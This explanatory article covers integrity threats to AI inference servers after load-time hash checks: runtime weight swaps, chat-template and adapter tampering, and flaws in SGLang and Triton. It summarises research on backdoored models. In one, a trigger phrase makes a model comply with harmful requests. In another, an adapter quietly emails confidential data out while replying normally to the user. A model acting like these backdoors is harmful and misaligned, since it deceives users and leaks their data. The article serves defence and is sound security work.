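# Attacks on AI inference pipelines after the model has passed its load-time integrity check

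## How a model is served, and what a load-time check covers

An inference server is the software that holds a trained AI model in memory and answers requests with it. The model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, so operators worried about tampering usually start by protecting those. In a load-time check, a program compares the weight files with a trusted value as the server loads them, and the server starts only if they match. The check runs once, but the server may then answer requests for weeks. During that time, someone with the right access can change the weights in memory, or change the code that prepares the model's input or handles its output.

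Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells verifiable AI hosting, explains its checks using a language model with 140 GB of weight files, or about 70 billion weights at two bytes each. If a server loads these files at 09:00 and their hash matches the published one, that match alone doesn't show that the server used the same weights to produce an answer at 10:00.

### The path of one request

A chat application sends the user's question over the network to the server, in this case vLLM, a widely used open-source one. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the server runs an API server process that handles web traffic and text, an engine core process that schedules requests, and a worker process for each GPU (the processor that does the model's arithmetic). Only the workers compute with the weights. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes and would hold the 140 GB of weights in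 four shares of about 35 GB.

The API server first parses the request, which contains the user's text, the name of the model, and sometimes settings for how random the answer should be. An operator can add middleware, which is code that handles incoming requests and outgoing responses. In vLLM, this takes one setting that names the Python code to import.

The next component is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into a single text, with markers that show where each speaker begins. A language model needs this because it only continues a sequence. Because the template is a program, it can also insert text that nobody typed. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two models fine-tuned from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct uses instruction tags around the user's message, Zephyr-7B uses tags that name the speaker, and either performs drastically worse with the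 wrong tags. vLLM reads the template from the tokenizer's configuration, not from the weights, and the operator can supply a different one at launch.

The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer also has its own files, and vLLM can load them from a different location than the model. Another vLLM setting, off by default, lets the server run code downloaded with the model or tokenizer. Where these steps run varies by system. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, which splits serving among separate components, the front end that receives web requests also applies the template and tokenizes the text, according to NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow*. An attacker can therefore tamper with either step there without access to a GPU.

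The workers then run the token numbers through the model's layers, using small GPU programs called kernels to multiply by the weights in GPU memory. vLLM offers more than a dozen sets of kernels for ordinary matrix multiplication alone, and it can keep compiled code in a cache directory. Other settings control quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. vLLM splits and quantizes weights while it loads them, so the bytes in GPU memory can differ from the bytes in the file even when nothing is wrong. A hash of GPU memory therefore may not match the publisher's hash.

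Each pass produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and sampling turns the scores into a choice. The usual rule gives token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "approve" with a score of 2 and "deny" with a score of 1. At *T* = 1 the server picks "approve" 73% of the time, and at *T* = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. A few lines of code that add 2 to the score for "deny" would reverse the first result, to 73% for "deny", without touching a single weight. vLLM has a slot for code of this type, the logits processor, and it has honest uses such as banning certain words. The default settings come from a file as well. By SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*, that server (another open-source one) takes several of them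 from a configuration file supplied with the model, and any request can override them.

The chosen token is added to the sequence, and the workers run again for the next one. As tokens arrive, the API server decodes them into text. Parsers separate the model's reasoning from its answer and pick out calls to external tools. The operator may apply a content filter, and the server streams the result to the user, often through a proxy. For speed, vLLM keeps tokenizing, decoding and streaming on the CPU, separate from the loop that runs the model.

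### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. If one digit of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Someone who gets the right 32 bytes from a trusted source can therefore check 140 GB of data from an untrusted one. The computer has to read every byte to do this, which takes several minutes for a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025) in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. That is one reason to run the check only once.

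A digital signature authenticates the source of the expected 32-byte hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. The signature is not evidence that the model is good or that the publisher kept the key safe.

With a single hash over the whole file, checking any part of it means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Split a file into four blocks, A, B, C and D, and hash each one. Hash the first two hashes together, then the last two, then hash those two results together:

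root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

To check block C alone, a program hashes C, combines the result with the stored H(D), combines that with the stored hash for the A–B pair, and compares the outcome with the root. It doesn't have to read A, B or D. Tinfoil cuts weights into 4 KB blocks, so 140 GB of weights makes about 34 million blocks. A tree that joined hashes in pairs would need 26 levels, but Tinfoil uses dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that joins 128 hashes at a time and so needs only four. The stored hashes add about 0.8% to the size, or a little over 1 GB here. Whenever a program reads a block from the disk, dm-verity checks it against the root and returns an error if it does not match.

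### Enclaves and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware shields from everything else on the machine. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines it as providing some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot read or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the code. These parties can include the host's operating system, its administrators, the cloud provider and the owner of the hardware. Conventional security depends on trusting all of them. The group excludes long, invasive physical attacks on the chip and attacks that only make the service unavailable. The assurance of secrecy also assumes that nothing leaks through side channels such as timing or power use.

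Attestation lets an outside party check what a machine is running. *RFC 9334*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among an attester, the device that produces evidence about itself; a verifier, which compares the evidence with reference values from a known-good system; and a relying party, which acts on the result. In their example of a device starting up, the built-in firmware measures the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. This evidence describes the software as it was at startup. Tinfoil makes the same point about enclaves, whose signed report covers the state at launch, before the weights are loaded from disk. Tinfoil therefore puts the Merkle root into the kernel's start-up settings, which the hardware measures. A customer can then tell from the report that the enclave can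 load weights from disk only if they match the root. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity is no longer involved. This helps speed, as Tinfoil notes, but it also means that dm-verity no longer protects the weights.

### From 09:00 to 10:00

Suppose the check at 09:00 used the right hash, was run by a program that had not been tampered with, and correctly found a match. Any of the following could still be different by 10:00, even though the files matched at 09:00.

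- The file on disk. The workers have normally copied the weights to the GPUs by now, so a replaced file has no effect until a restart or a reload.
- The copy in the operating system's file cache. Linux keeps recently read parts of files in ordinary memory and answers later reads from there, and vLLM has a loading option that fills this cache in advance. The cached copy and the disk can disagree, so a program that hashes "the file" a second time may be looking at only one of them.
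- The copy in GPU memory. This is the one that produces answers. If the model is too big for the GPUs, vLLM can also leave part of it in ordinary memory and bring it across on every pass.
- An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. By vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, an operator can allow the server to load adapters while it runs, or to replace one under the same name. The developers warn against this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. The 140 GB stay exactly as they were.
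- The chat template, which sits in the API server's memory as text.
- The GPU code, meaning the kernels themselves or a compiled version in the cache.
- The answer after it leaves the model. A parser, a filter, middleware or a proxy can each rewrite it.

The first three are new instances of a familiar problem. *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks a resource before using it, when the resource can change in between and invalidate the check. In one of its examples, an attacker swaps a browser add-on after the browser has verified the file but before the add-on runs. Security writers call this TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use"; a plainer name is the check-to-use gap.

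On a model server, the gap between checking the weights and using them has two parts. The first runs from hashing the file to the GPU's first computation with it. Spoczynski and Melara point out that the CPU does the hashing and the GPU does the computing, so an attacker who can reach GPU memory, or the link between the two processors, can alter the weights after they pass the check. This part may last only minutes, but it is longer if the server relies on a saved result from an earlier check. Slow hashing encourages this practice, and the saved result can go stale. The second part begins when loading ends. Each request uses the weights again, so a server that has run for three weeks without a restart has a three-week gap.

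MITRE suggests locking the resource before the check, so that nothing can change it before use, or checking it again afterwards. Shortening the gap between check and use makes an attack harder but does not remove the flaw. Checking each block as it is read from disk, as dm-verity does, removes most of the first part of the gap but does not shorten the second.

Tampering can also happen before the load-time check and still go undetected. If someone edited the chat template at 08:00, an hour before the check, and the check hashed only the weight files, the weights would correctly pass. An attack that "passes the load-time check" therefore either happened after the check or changed something the check didn't cover, and the two cases need different remedies. Repeating the same check every minute could detect a later change to the weights, provided it reads the copy that the GPU is using, but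 it would never detect the edited template. Hashing the whole model folder would detect an edited template in that folder, but not one that the operator supplies from elsewhere at launch, or a change made in memory at 09:30.

### Four attackers

Which of these changes are realistic depends on the access an attacker starts with.

A remote client can only send requests, which usually affect nothing but the client's own answers. But some servers also accept management commands as ordinary requests. For example, a client can load an adapter into vLLM with one web request if the operator has enabled the feature and the client can reach the endpoint for it. A client who finds a flaw in the server's code may gain much more access.

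Another tenant runs a separate virtual machine or container on the same hardware and has no account on the victim's server. The tenant and the victim share physical memory chips and perhaps a GPU. Spoczynski and Melara list such tenants among the parties their design does not trust.

An insider with administrator rights can log in to the host, edit files, change settings, restart the server, and, on an ordinary machine, read and write the memory of running programs. The load-time check constrains this person somewhat, because an altered weight file will fail it at the next restart unless the insider can also switch off the check or replace the trusted value.

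The service operator doesn't need to break in, because it chooses the model, the template and the code, and also runs the check. Tinfoil, for example, starts from the suspicion that a provider might quietly serve a more heavily quantized version of the model the customer requested. If the operator of the 140 GB model reports that the hash matched at 09:00, the customer has only the operator's word for it. Hardware signs the attestation report to give the customer evidence that the operator cannot forge.

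## The view that load-time checking is enough if the host is secured

An operator can accept the check-to-use gap, verifying the complete set of model files once, as the server loads them, and relying on ordinary security to keep attackers off the host (the machine and operating system on which the server runs). Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, comes close to this position with a proposed file check for KServe, an open-source platform that runs model servers on clusters of machines. Kliukovkin treats the storage service and the network as hostile but trusts the machine, its system software and every program that shares the server's files. The check runs once, at startup. Kliukovkin acknowledges that someone could change the files afterwards and leaves repeated checking to future work.

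### Checking a signed manifest

A signed manifest is a list of files with a hash for each, plus one signature over the whole list. Suppose a producer releases the 140 GB model as 30 weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer file and a chat template. The producer hashes all 33 files, writes the names and hashes in a standard form, and signs the result. The hashes take up about 1 KB. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this over signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine a validly signed old tokenizer with validly signed new weights.

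On the server, the check has three steps:

1. The verifier confirms that the signature is valid and that it comes from a signer the operator trusts. Without the second condition, an attacker could alter the model and sign it with a different key.
2. It hashes every model file on the disk.
3. It compares the two lists, and fails if a hash differs, a listed file is missing, or there is a file that the list doesn't mention.

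Extra files matter because vLLM can run code that comes with a model, and an attacker can add a 34th file without changing the original 33.

Kliukovkin points out that a valid signature can still belong to the wrong model, because an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version or a different model signed by the same producer. The KServe proposal therefore also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version. Alternatively, the operator can put the expected hash in the service's settings. In strict mode, the server doesn't start if the signature is missing or the verifier crashes, because an attacker who can replace a model file can also delete the signature next to it.

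### The BadEngram verifier

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack and a check that detects it. The attack targets a recent type of language model with a built-in memory, which uses short sequences of input tokens to look up entries in a large table of learned values. A small set of other weights, the fusion parameters, determines how each retrieved entry enters the model's computation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, has 176 billion parameters. About 51 billion of them are in the table, and only 32.8 million, stored in six tensors (arrays of weights), are fusion parameters.

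Fogel and colleagues retrained those six tensors, 0.019% of the model, so that a trigger phrase would make it comply with harmful requests. They trained one altered copy for each of two standard sets of such requests. With the trigger, the copies gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the test requests in one set and 64.0% in the other. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one altered copy scored 84% and the original 87%. An operator who tested the altered model without knowing the trigger would have had little reason to suspect it.

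A hash comparison works even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Fogel and colleagues wrote a verifier that uses a signed manifest to tie an approved version of the model to the hash of every weight file. If the memory is a separate download, the manifest also covers it and records which version of the main model it belongs to. The verifier rejects missing, additional or modified files before loading. When they ran it on the full Qwen model, it accepted the original and rejected the altered copy, flagging exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. They tested one attack on one model, but the result should generalize because changing a byte changes the hash, whatever the attacker's purpose. The coverage has to be complete, because a verifier that hashed only the memory table would have accepted the altered model, since the attack didn't change the table.

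Fogel and colleagues say their verifier doesn't detect a model that was already malicious when the producer signed it, a compromise of the signing or build systems, or changes made after verification, while the model is running. They add that some serving setups keep the memory table in the host's ordinary memory, where an attacker might tamper with it during service, though they didn't try this.

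### What the standard tools cover, and when they run

The main standard for model manifests is OMS, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), one OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together. The signature is stored in a separate file, so producers don't have to repackage the model. They can sign with an ordinary private key, a company certificate, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as an email account, and records the signing in a public log. CoSAI describes short-lived certificates as an emerging standard, because a thief who steals a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious models.

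According to its documentation, the signing library, Sigstore's *model_signing*, hashes every file in a model's folder, or pieces of large files, except for paths the user chooses to ignore. A chat template in that folder therefore gets the same protection as the weights. In practice, signing often covers less. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which presents an attack through the templates around a model, describes deployments that sign only the weights, container images or program files and let templates be edited freely. Signing the whole release and verifying it at inference time would prevent that attack. The tools also allow exceptions during verification. NVIDIA's instructions for signed agent skills (packages that extend what an AI agent can do) mention an option to tolerate extra unsigned files, but recommend strict checking for production releases.

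CoSAI advises verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Mihai Maruseac of Google, who leads the signing project, more broadly recommends signing a model when training it and verifying it at every use. A server uses its weights on every request, so taken literally, this advice would go well beyond a load-time check. The tools don't check that often. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, the system that many operators use to run software in containers across a cluster. When someone starts a model server with the right label, the add-on first runs a small separate container that verifies the model, and the server starts only if the check passes.

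Kliukovkin notes that even this arrangement can leave a load unchecked. If the server's container alone crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the preliminary container again, so the server can reload files that nobody has verified since the original start.

A signature protects a model only if it is checked, and by 2026 signing was more widespread than checking. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google and the model-sharing site Kaggle tested automatic signing at upload. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. For checking signatures, Sigstore described its Kubernetes add-on as alpha software, and Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* lists it as an early-access feature. Kliukovkin, whose proposal for KServe was still under review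 in July 2026, describes enforcement by model servers as still manual.

Many users also run a quantized copy made by someone other than the model's original producer, and the producer's signature doesn't cover that copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for such copies. None disclosed enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly from its source. The main obstacle was missing information. When Liu and Tsai worked out two undisclosed settings for four of the repositories, they could reproduce seven of eight files bit for bit. As they point out, a signature from the person who made the copy would prove only who signed it. A dishonest converter could validly sign a backdoored copy too. An operator who wants a meaningful load-time check should therefore quantize the signed original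 in-house and record the hash of the result.

### Model swaps and control of the host

In a model swap, an attacker replaces the legitimate model with a poisoned one trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider checksums the most promising defense. The developer signs each saved version of the weights and verifies its origin at every stage of development. They regard poisoned training data as a bigger danger than direct changes to weights, which they consider fairly easy to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise, both of which visibly damage the model. In BadEngram, however, the altered model answered ordinary questions almost as well as before. Performance tests could therefore miss a careful edit, so checksums may matter even more than Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

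Banerjee and Aarne would add controls on who can deploy a model. More than one person should have to authorize each deployment, someone independent should confirm that the deployed model matches the approved one, and logs should record who approved it and what testing took place. They also want operators to compare the served model with reference hashes periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, because they don't think a single check is enough.

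For the host itself, the research organization RAND gives a list of controls. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends that operators

- restrict access to the weights by role and privilege,
- keep them on secure servers and not on local devices,
- encrypt them in storage and in transit, and
- use hardware-based encryption for the stored copy.

RAND designed these controls mostly to prevent theft. The threats listed beside them are mainly model theft and extraction, although some of the explanations also mention tampering. Encryption in storage and in transit does not protect the copy that the GPU computes with. After the model loads, the access restrictions are the most important of these controls, because they limit who can reach the running server.

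RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials, misconfiguration, weak isolation and tampered packaging as routes for altering a model, and rates such attacks as moderately difficult with severe consequences. A manifest addresses suppliers and packaging, as long as the signer is honest and nobody has stolen the key. Access control has to address the other routes. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a similar division in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. A gate verifies signatures and origins before a model enters a trusted environment, where minimal permissions, limited network and file access, and central logging then apply. They haven't yet tested the design, and they warn that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

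### Why check again on a machine the attacker controls?

The main argument for checking the weights only at load time is that an attacker who can alter them later could already attack the system in other ways. On an ordinary machine, writing into the memory of another running program takes administrator rights or something close to them. An insider with those rights could also read every user's messages, rewrite answers before they are sent, or replace the server program, and one of these may be easier than changing the weights.

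If the operator adds a second check at 09:45 on the same machine, the insider can switch it off, replace the trusted hash, change the checking program so that it always reports a match, or point the check at an untouched copy of the weights. The second check would still detect accidents and careless attackers, but it would not reliably detect this insider. On this view, the operator would do better to spend the money on reducing the number of administrators, requiring two-person approval and strengthening isolation, which protect the users' messages and the server's code as well as the weights.

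Kliukovkin reasons the same way about configuration. Anyone who can rewrite the service's specification can defeat every check on the files, so the cluster's access rules must prevent that. The load-time check protects against people who don't control the host: whoever runs the storage service, the website that distributes the model, or the network in between. It is therefore still useful, even though an insider who can rewrite the specification could disable it before the next restart.

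The load-time check can also add almost no time. Kliukovkin measured it on a 140 GB artifact, the size of the model in the running example. A plain download took 37 minutes, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards increased the total by 53%, to 57 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. That machine had only 32 GB of memory, and a server with enough memory to hold the whole file might avoid much of the second read. A check during service, however, cannot overlap with a download, and it must also read the copy in GPU memory, whose bytes can legitimately differ from the file.

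This argument's weak point is that "control of the host" covers very different degrees of access. Kliukovkin mentions two kinds of people who could change the files after the check without being full administrators: someone who runs another container alongside the server, and an operator allowed to run commands inside the server's group of containers. The KServe design makes the files read-only for the server but leaves other containers' access to the cluster's policy.

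Access control also gives the least protection against the people who set it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

### What the position rests on

The case for checking once and then guarding the host depends on three claims.

- *Nobody can change the weights after loading without controlling the host.* If someone could do it with an ordinary request, from another tenant's virtual machine or with a minor account, the argument about the insider at 09:30 would not apply. The attacker would then have changed the model without gaining the power to disable a second check.
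- *Unchanged weights mean unchanged behavior.* This is false if the manifest lists only the weights, as with the chat template edited at 08:00. Signing the whole release makes the claim more plausible, but still leaves out the server's own code and its launch settings.
- *Stronger checks cost too much or can be fooled.* Kliukovkin's figures describe hashing files at startup, so they don't settle what it would cost to check GPU memory during service. The argument about fooling the check is stronger, but it assumes that the check runs where the attacker can alter it. It has much less force against a check that runs on separate hardware, or one that a customer carries out from outside.

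## Replacing weights through the server's own update functions

An attacker may not need control of the host to change weights after loading, because inference servers have functions for updating them. A training program or an operator sends a request, and the running server swaps some or all of its weights. Anyone else who can send the same request can also change the model, even without an account on the machine.

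### Why servers accept new weights without restarting

These update functions are used most heavily in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RL teams generate the answers on ordinary inference servers, whose copy of the weights is out of date after each training step. Hao, Hegde and colleagues explain in *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (2026) that the server needs recent weights so that its answers give the trainer useful feedback. If an update arrives while the server is answering, vLLM can drop the unfinished answers, complete them first, or pause them and continue with the new weights, in which case a single answer comes from two versions of the model.

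*Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), from LMSYS, the nonprofit that hosts SGLang, compares ways to update a model with a trillion weights. Loading them from files on disk takes several minutes, broadcasting them from the trainer takes about 50 seconds, and copying them directly between the machines' memories takes about 7 seconds.

Operators who don't train models also have reasons to update weights on a running server. A developer who proposed live updates for SGLang's image and video engine mentioned comparing two versions of a model by switching between them without downtime. A company may also want to serve many customers from one base model in GPU memory, each with a small adapter. SGLang can load or remove adapters while it runs, and by default it has room on the GPU for eight at a time, counting the plain base model as one.

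A new SGLang server can copy its weights from the GPU memory of a server that is already running. For DeepSeek-R1, this cuts loading from several minutes to seconds and saves about 600 GB of local storage, according to LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025). But the new server has no local weight files to hash. If someone had already altered the first server's weights, the new server would copy the alteration.

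### How an update works

A weight update in vLLM has four steps. The trainer and the server open a communication channel, the server prepares to receive weights, the trainer sends them in one or more batches, and the server does any final processing, such as quantization. With each batch, the trainer supplies the name, number format and shape of every array so the server can put it in the right place. Hao and colleagues describe no hash or signature at any step. The web version of these functions works only if the operator has turned on a developer mode.

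A newer method makes it even harder to compare the weights with a published hash. According to vLLM (2026), the trainer splits the weights into a share for each GPU before sending them, so no worker receives the complete arrays that a publisher would have hashed.

In SGLang, the caller can replace the weights by naming a folder or model to load from, sending the arrays in the request, or broadcasting them from the training machines. The caller can attach a version label, and the server can later report which parts of an answer came from which version. The label is only text that the caller chooses, and a separate function can change it without changing the weights. The documented fields for loading from disk or sending arrays don't include an expected hash or a signature.

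SGLang-Omni, a related project for audio models, comes closest to checking updated weights. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* describes a function that computes a SHA-256 hash from the name, format, shape and bytes of each loaded array, then combines the hashes into one checksum for each GPU process. An operator could run it after an update and compare the result with a trusted value. However, the function runs only on request, and the worker stops responding until it finishes.

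### The July 2026 notice on SGLang

On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published notice VU#281278 on six flaws in SGLang, which Apoorv Dayal had reported. Three of them involve the functions for moving weights and adapters:

- *Loading an adapter from data in the request.* An attacker can run code on the server without logging in. SGLang filtered out dangerous content with a list of forbidden items, and the list was incomplete.
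- *Updating weights from disk.* If the new model uses an older file format, loading it can run code hidden in the file.
- *Broadcasting weights.* Where the operator has set no API key (a password that programs send with each request), a remote attacker can have the server broadcast its weights and so steal the whole model.

The two code-execution flaws come from pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. A program that reads a pickle file follows those instructions, so an attacker can write harmful ones for it to run. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the arrays and their metadata.

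An attacker can launch all three attacks over the network. OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, rates the severity of the adapter flaw, which requires no privileges or user action, at 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), which covers updating from disk, has the same score. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* classifies the flaw that allows the theft of weights as missing authentication for a critical function.

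CERT/CC advised operators to keep the service off untrusted networks, separate it from other systems, disable functions they don't use, and turn off a default setting that lets SGLang's processes exchange pickle data. No patch was available at publication, though the maintainers had begun replacing pickle in parts of the code. CERT/CC had tried to coordinate with them without success.

In September 2025, *CVE-2025-10164* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, had already described a similar flaw in the function that takes arrays from a request. An exploit was already public, and the developers had not replied to the report. They later fixed the flaw in version 0.5.4, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *SGLang Remote Code Execution Vulnerability via Unsafe Deserialization in update_weights_from_tensor* (2025).

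It is only partly clear what the maintainers have fixed since July 2026. The package index for SGLang (2026) lists seven releases between the notice and October 30. By December, SGLang required a separate administrator key for the weight-update functions. Without that key, the server refuses the request, even with the ordinary API key. A copy of the SGLang page from June describes the same functions without this requirement, so the default has changed. The usual functions for loading and unloading adapters also require the administrator key, but the adapter documentation doesn't mention the variant with the flaw.

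Requiring a key blocks callers who don't have one, but it doesn't make the loading code safe to expose to those who do. In mid-August, OSV still listed no fixed version for the disk flaw. It listed releases up to 0.5.15 as affected, but that may only have been the newest release the reporter had tested, so a later version number doesn't prove that the flaw is fixed.

### Running code and accepting different weights

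These flaws can do two kinds of harm. In the first, the attacker's code runs during the update with the server program's rights, which typically include reading users' messages and changing answers. The attacker may also be able to disable later integrity checks. The new weights only deliver the code and might never produce an answer.

In the other, the server receives a valid set of weights that the operator didn't choose. The attacker might send a retrained copy of the same open model, with arrays of the same names and shapes. The attacker runs no code and exploits no bug, because the update function is working as designed. Replacing pickle with a safer format would not help. As with BadEngram, the operator might notice very little.

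This quieter harm is more awkward for load-time checking, because the attacker swaps the weights without gaining the power to disable a second check. CERT/CC doesn't report anyone replacing a whole model this way, so the evidence that it's possible is how the functions work and who could call them. The attack has been demonstrated for adapters.

### A malicious adapter on an intact base model

A LoRA adapter leaves the base weights alone and adds a correction to their result. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, the server with the adapter computes

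*y* = *W x* + (*α* / *r*) *B A x*

where *A* and *B* are two narrow matrices from the adapter, *r* (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 16,000 numbers each, so the adapter is about 3% of the size of *W*. It can still change every output of the layer. A hash of *W* is the same before and after, whether the program hashes the file or the copy in GPU memory.

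In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced an attack of this type that the security company Origin had published. The base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had half a billion weights, and the adapter had 8.8 million and took up 35 MB. Training the adapter on 270 example conversations took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. In 130 of them, the assistant received confidential drug research, emailed it to an outside address, and gave the user an ordinary reply that didn't mention the email. The other 140 showed normal behavior, including legitimate emails to colleagues, so that the model would not arouse suspicion by refusing or misusing email in general.

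Red Hat loaded the adapter into a running vLLM server and tried four prompts. The base model behaved properly on all four. With the adapter, the model sent the data out on both prompts that contained confidential research and behaved properly on the other two. The email tool was a stand-in that wrote to a local file. After Red Hat unloaded the adapter, the server offered only the clean base model again, so a later inspection of its weights would have found nothing wrong.

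The test shows that the base model's hash doesn't determine what the server will do, but with only four prompts on a very small model, it can't show how reliable the backdoor is. The trigger was a subject rather than a fixed phrase, so it is hard to find by searching for suspicious text. Red Hat says scanning the adapter file wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because an adapter is supposed to change behavior and there is no clean version to compare it with. It recommends monitoring the model's actions, such as tool calls that use an external address.

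Red Hat somewhat overstates what an attacker can do with access to the loading function. In its example, a request must specify the new adapter, so users who request the base model still get it. To affect them, the attacker must replace an adapter under a name they already use, or change the application's settings. The server must also be able to read the adapter file, which in the demonstration was on the same machine. The operator must have enabled vLLM's setting for loading adapters at runtime, despite the developers' warning. Red Hat, which sells tools for blocking the setting, says the enabled setting is not unusual in production configurations copied from development, but gives no figures.

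### The Triton chain

A remote client can also gain access to the server without using an update function. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published in August 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. Triton passes each request to a component called a backend, which runs models from a particular framework. The Python backend uses a region of shared memory to exchange data with the process that runs the model, and this was safe only if outsiders did not know the region's name.

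Wiz found that an oversized request could produce an error message containing the name of the backend's private shared memory region. Triton also lets clients pass inputs and outputs through their own shared memory, and it didn't check whether the region a client named belonged to the client or the backend. A remote client with no credentials could therefore read and write the backend's private memory using ordinary requests. That memory included the control data that the backend's processes use to communicate. Wiz described ways an attacker could corrupt that data to run code and take over the server, but withheld the remaining details.

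Wiz says the possible results include stolen models, intercepted user data, and manipulated answers. It didn't report altering any weights, but an attacker running code inside the server could do so in several ways, or could change the answers without altering the weights. NVIDIA released a fix in version 25.07, about eleven weeks after Wiz reported the problem.

A separate attack from the hacking contest Pwn2Own also began with a flaw in Triton's internal messages and needed no login. By combining that flaw with others, an attacker could run code as root, the account with full rights, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

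The Triton chain is consistent with the claim that changing weights requires control of the server, since an attacker who used it would gain that control first. Operators conclude from the claim that they can rely on guarding the host against insiders and stolen accounts. The chain weakens that conclusion because the attacker starts as a client who can only send requests. The open SGLang functions contradict the claim, since the caller could replace weights without controlling the host.

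### Is this just misconfiguration?

A defender of load-time checking can reply that no competent operator lets strangers call an administrative function. By default, SGLang accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, and vLLM's update functions are off until someone enables them. An attacker on the internet therefore needs the operator to have exposed the port or copied a development setting into production. Databases and web servers have the same problem, and it isn't usually treated as a reason to add a new kind of integrity check.

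This is largely right about the public internet. But a server that accepts connections only from its own machine can't serve an application running elsewhere, so many operators have to change that default. According to the same documentation, the server requires no API key by default. If it receives questions and new weights on the same port, opening that port for questions also exposes the functions that update the weights. Any compromised program inside a company's network that can reach the port could then call them.

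Authentication fixes most of this if it covers every route to the update functions. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which manages groups of inference servers, also exposes SGLang's function for updating from disk through its own system server, so an operator has to protect both routes. Attackers can also get or bypass the keys. One of the six flaws in the July notice made SGLang disclose API keys to callers when the operator had configured only the administrator key. A 2026 flaw in vLLM let clients use its API without the configured key, according to GitLab's advisory database. The trainer also needs a valid key, so anyone who breaks into the training machine gets one.

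Disabling the update functions is simpler and more reliable where nobody needs them. Constant updates are mostly needed on servers that generate answers for training, while a server for customers may keep the same weights for weeks. Its operator can load approved adapters at startup, as Red Hat recommends, and pin each one to a SHA-256 hash. Changing an adapter then requires a restart or a gradual switch to new servers.

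Neither measure covers a caller who has a valid key but sends the wrong weights. A signature check on every update would address that case. The server would have to verify the signature before parsing the file, because pickle can execute an attacker's code during parsing. It would also have to confirm the model's name and version, as in Kliukovkin's proposal. For a planned rollout or a new adapter, the operator could reuse the signed manifest from the load-time check.

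It fits reinforcement learning less well. The weights are minutes old and no publisher has approved them, so the trainer would have to sign them automatically, and an attacker who controlled the trainer could sign anything. Hashing would also be slow by comparison with the update itself. LMSYS updated a trillion weights in 7 seconds, but that many weights fill 1 TB even at one byte each, and hashing them takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Splitting the work across machines or hashing on the GPUs would narrow the difference.

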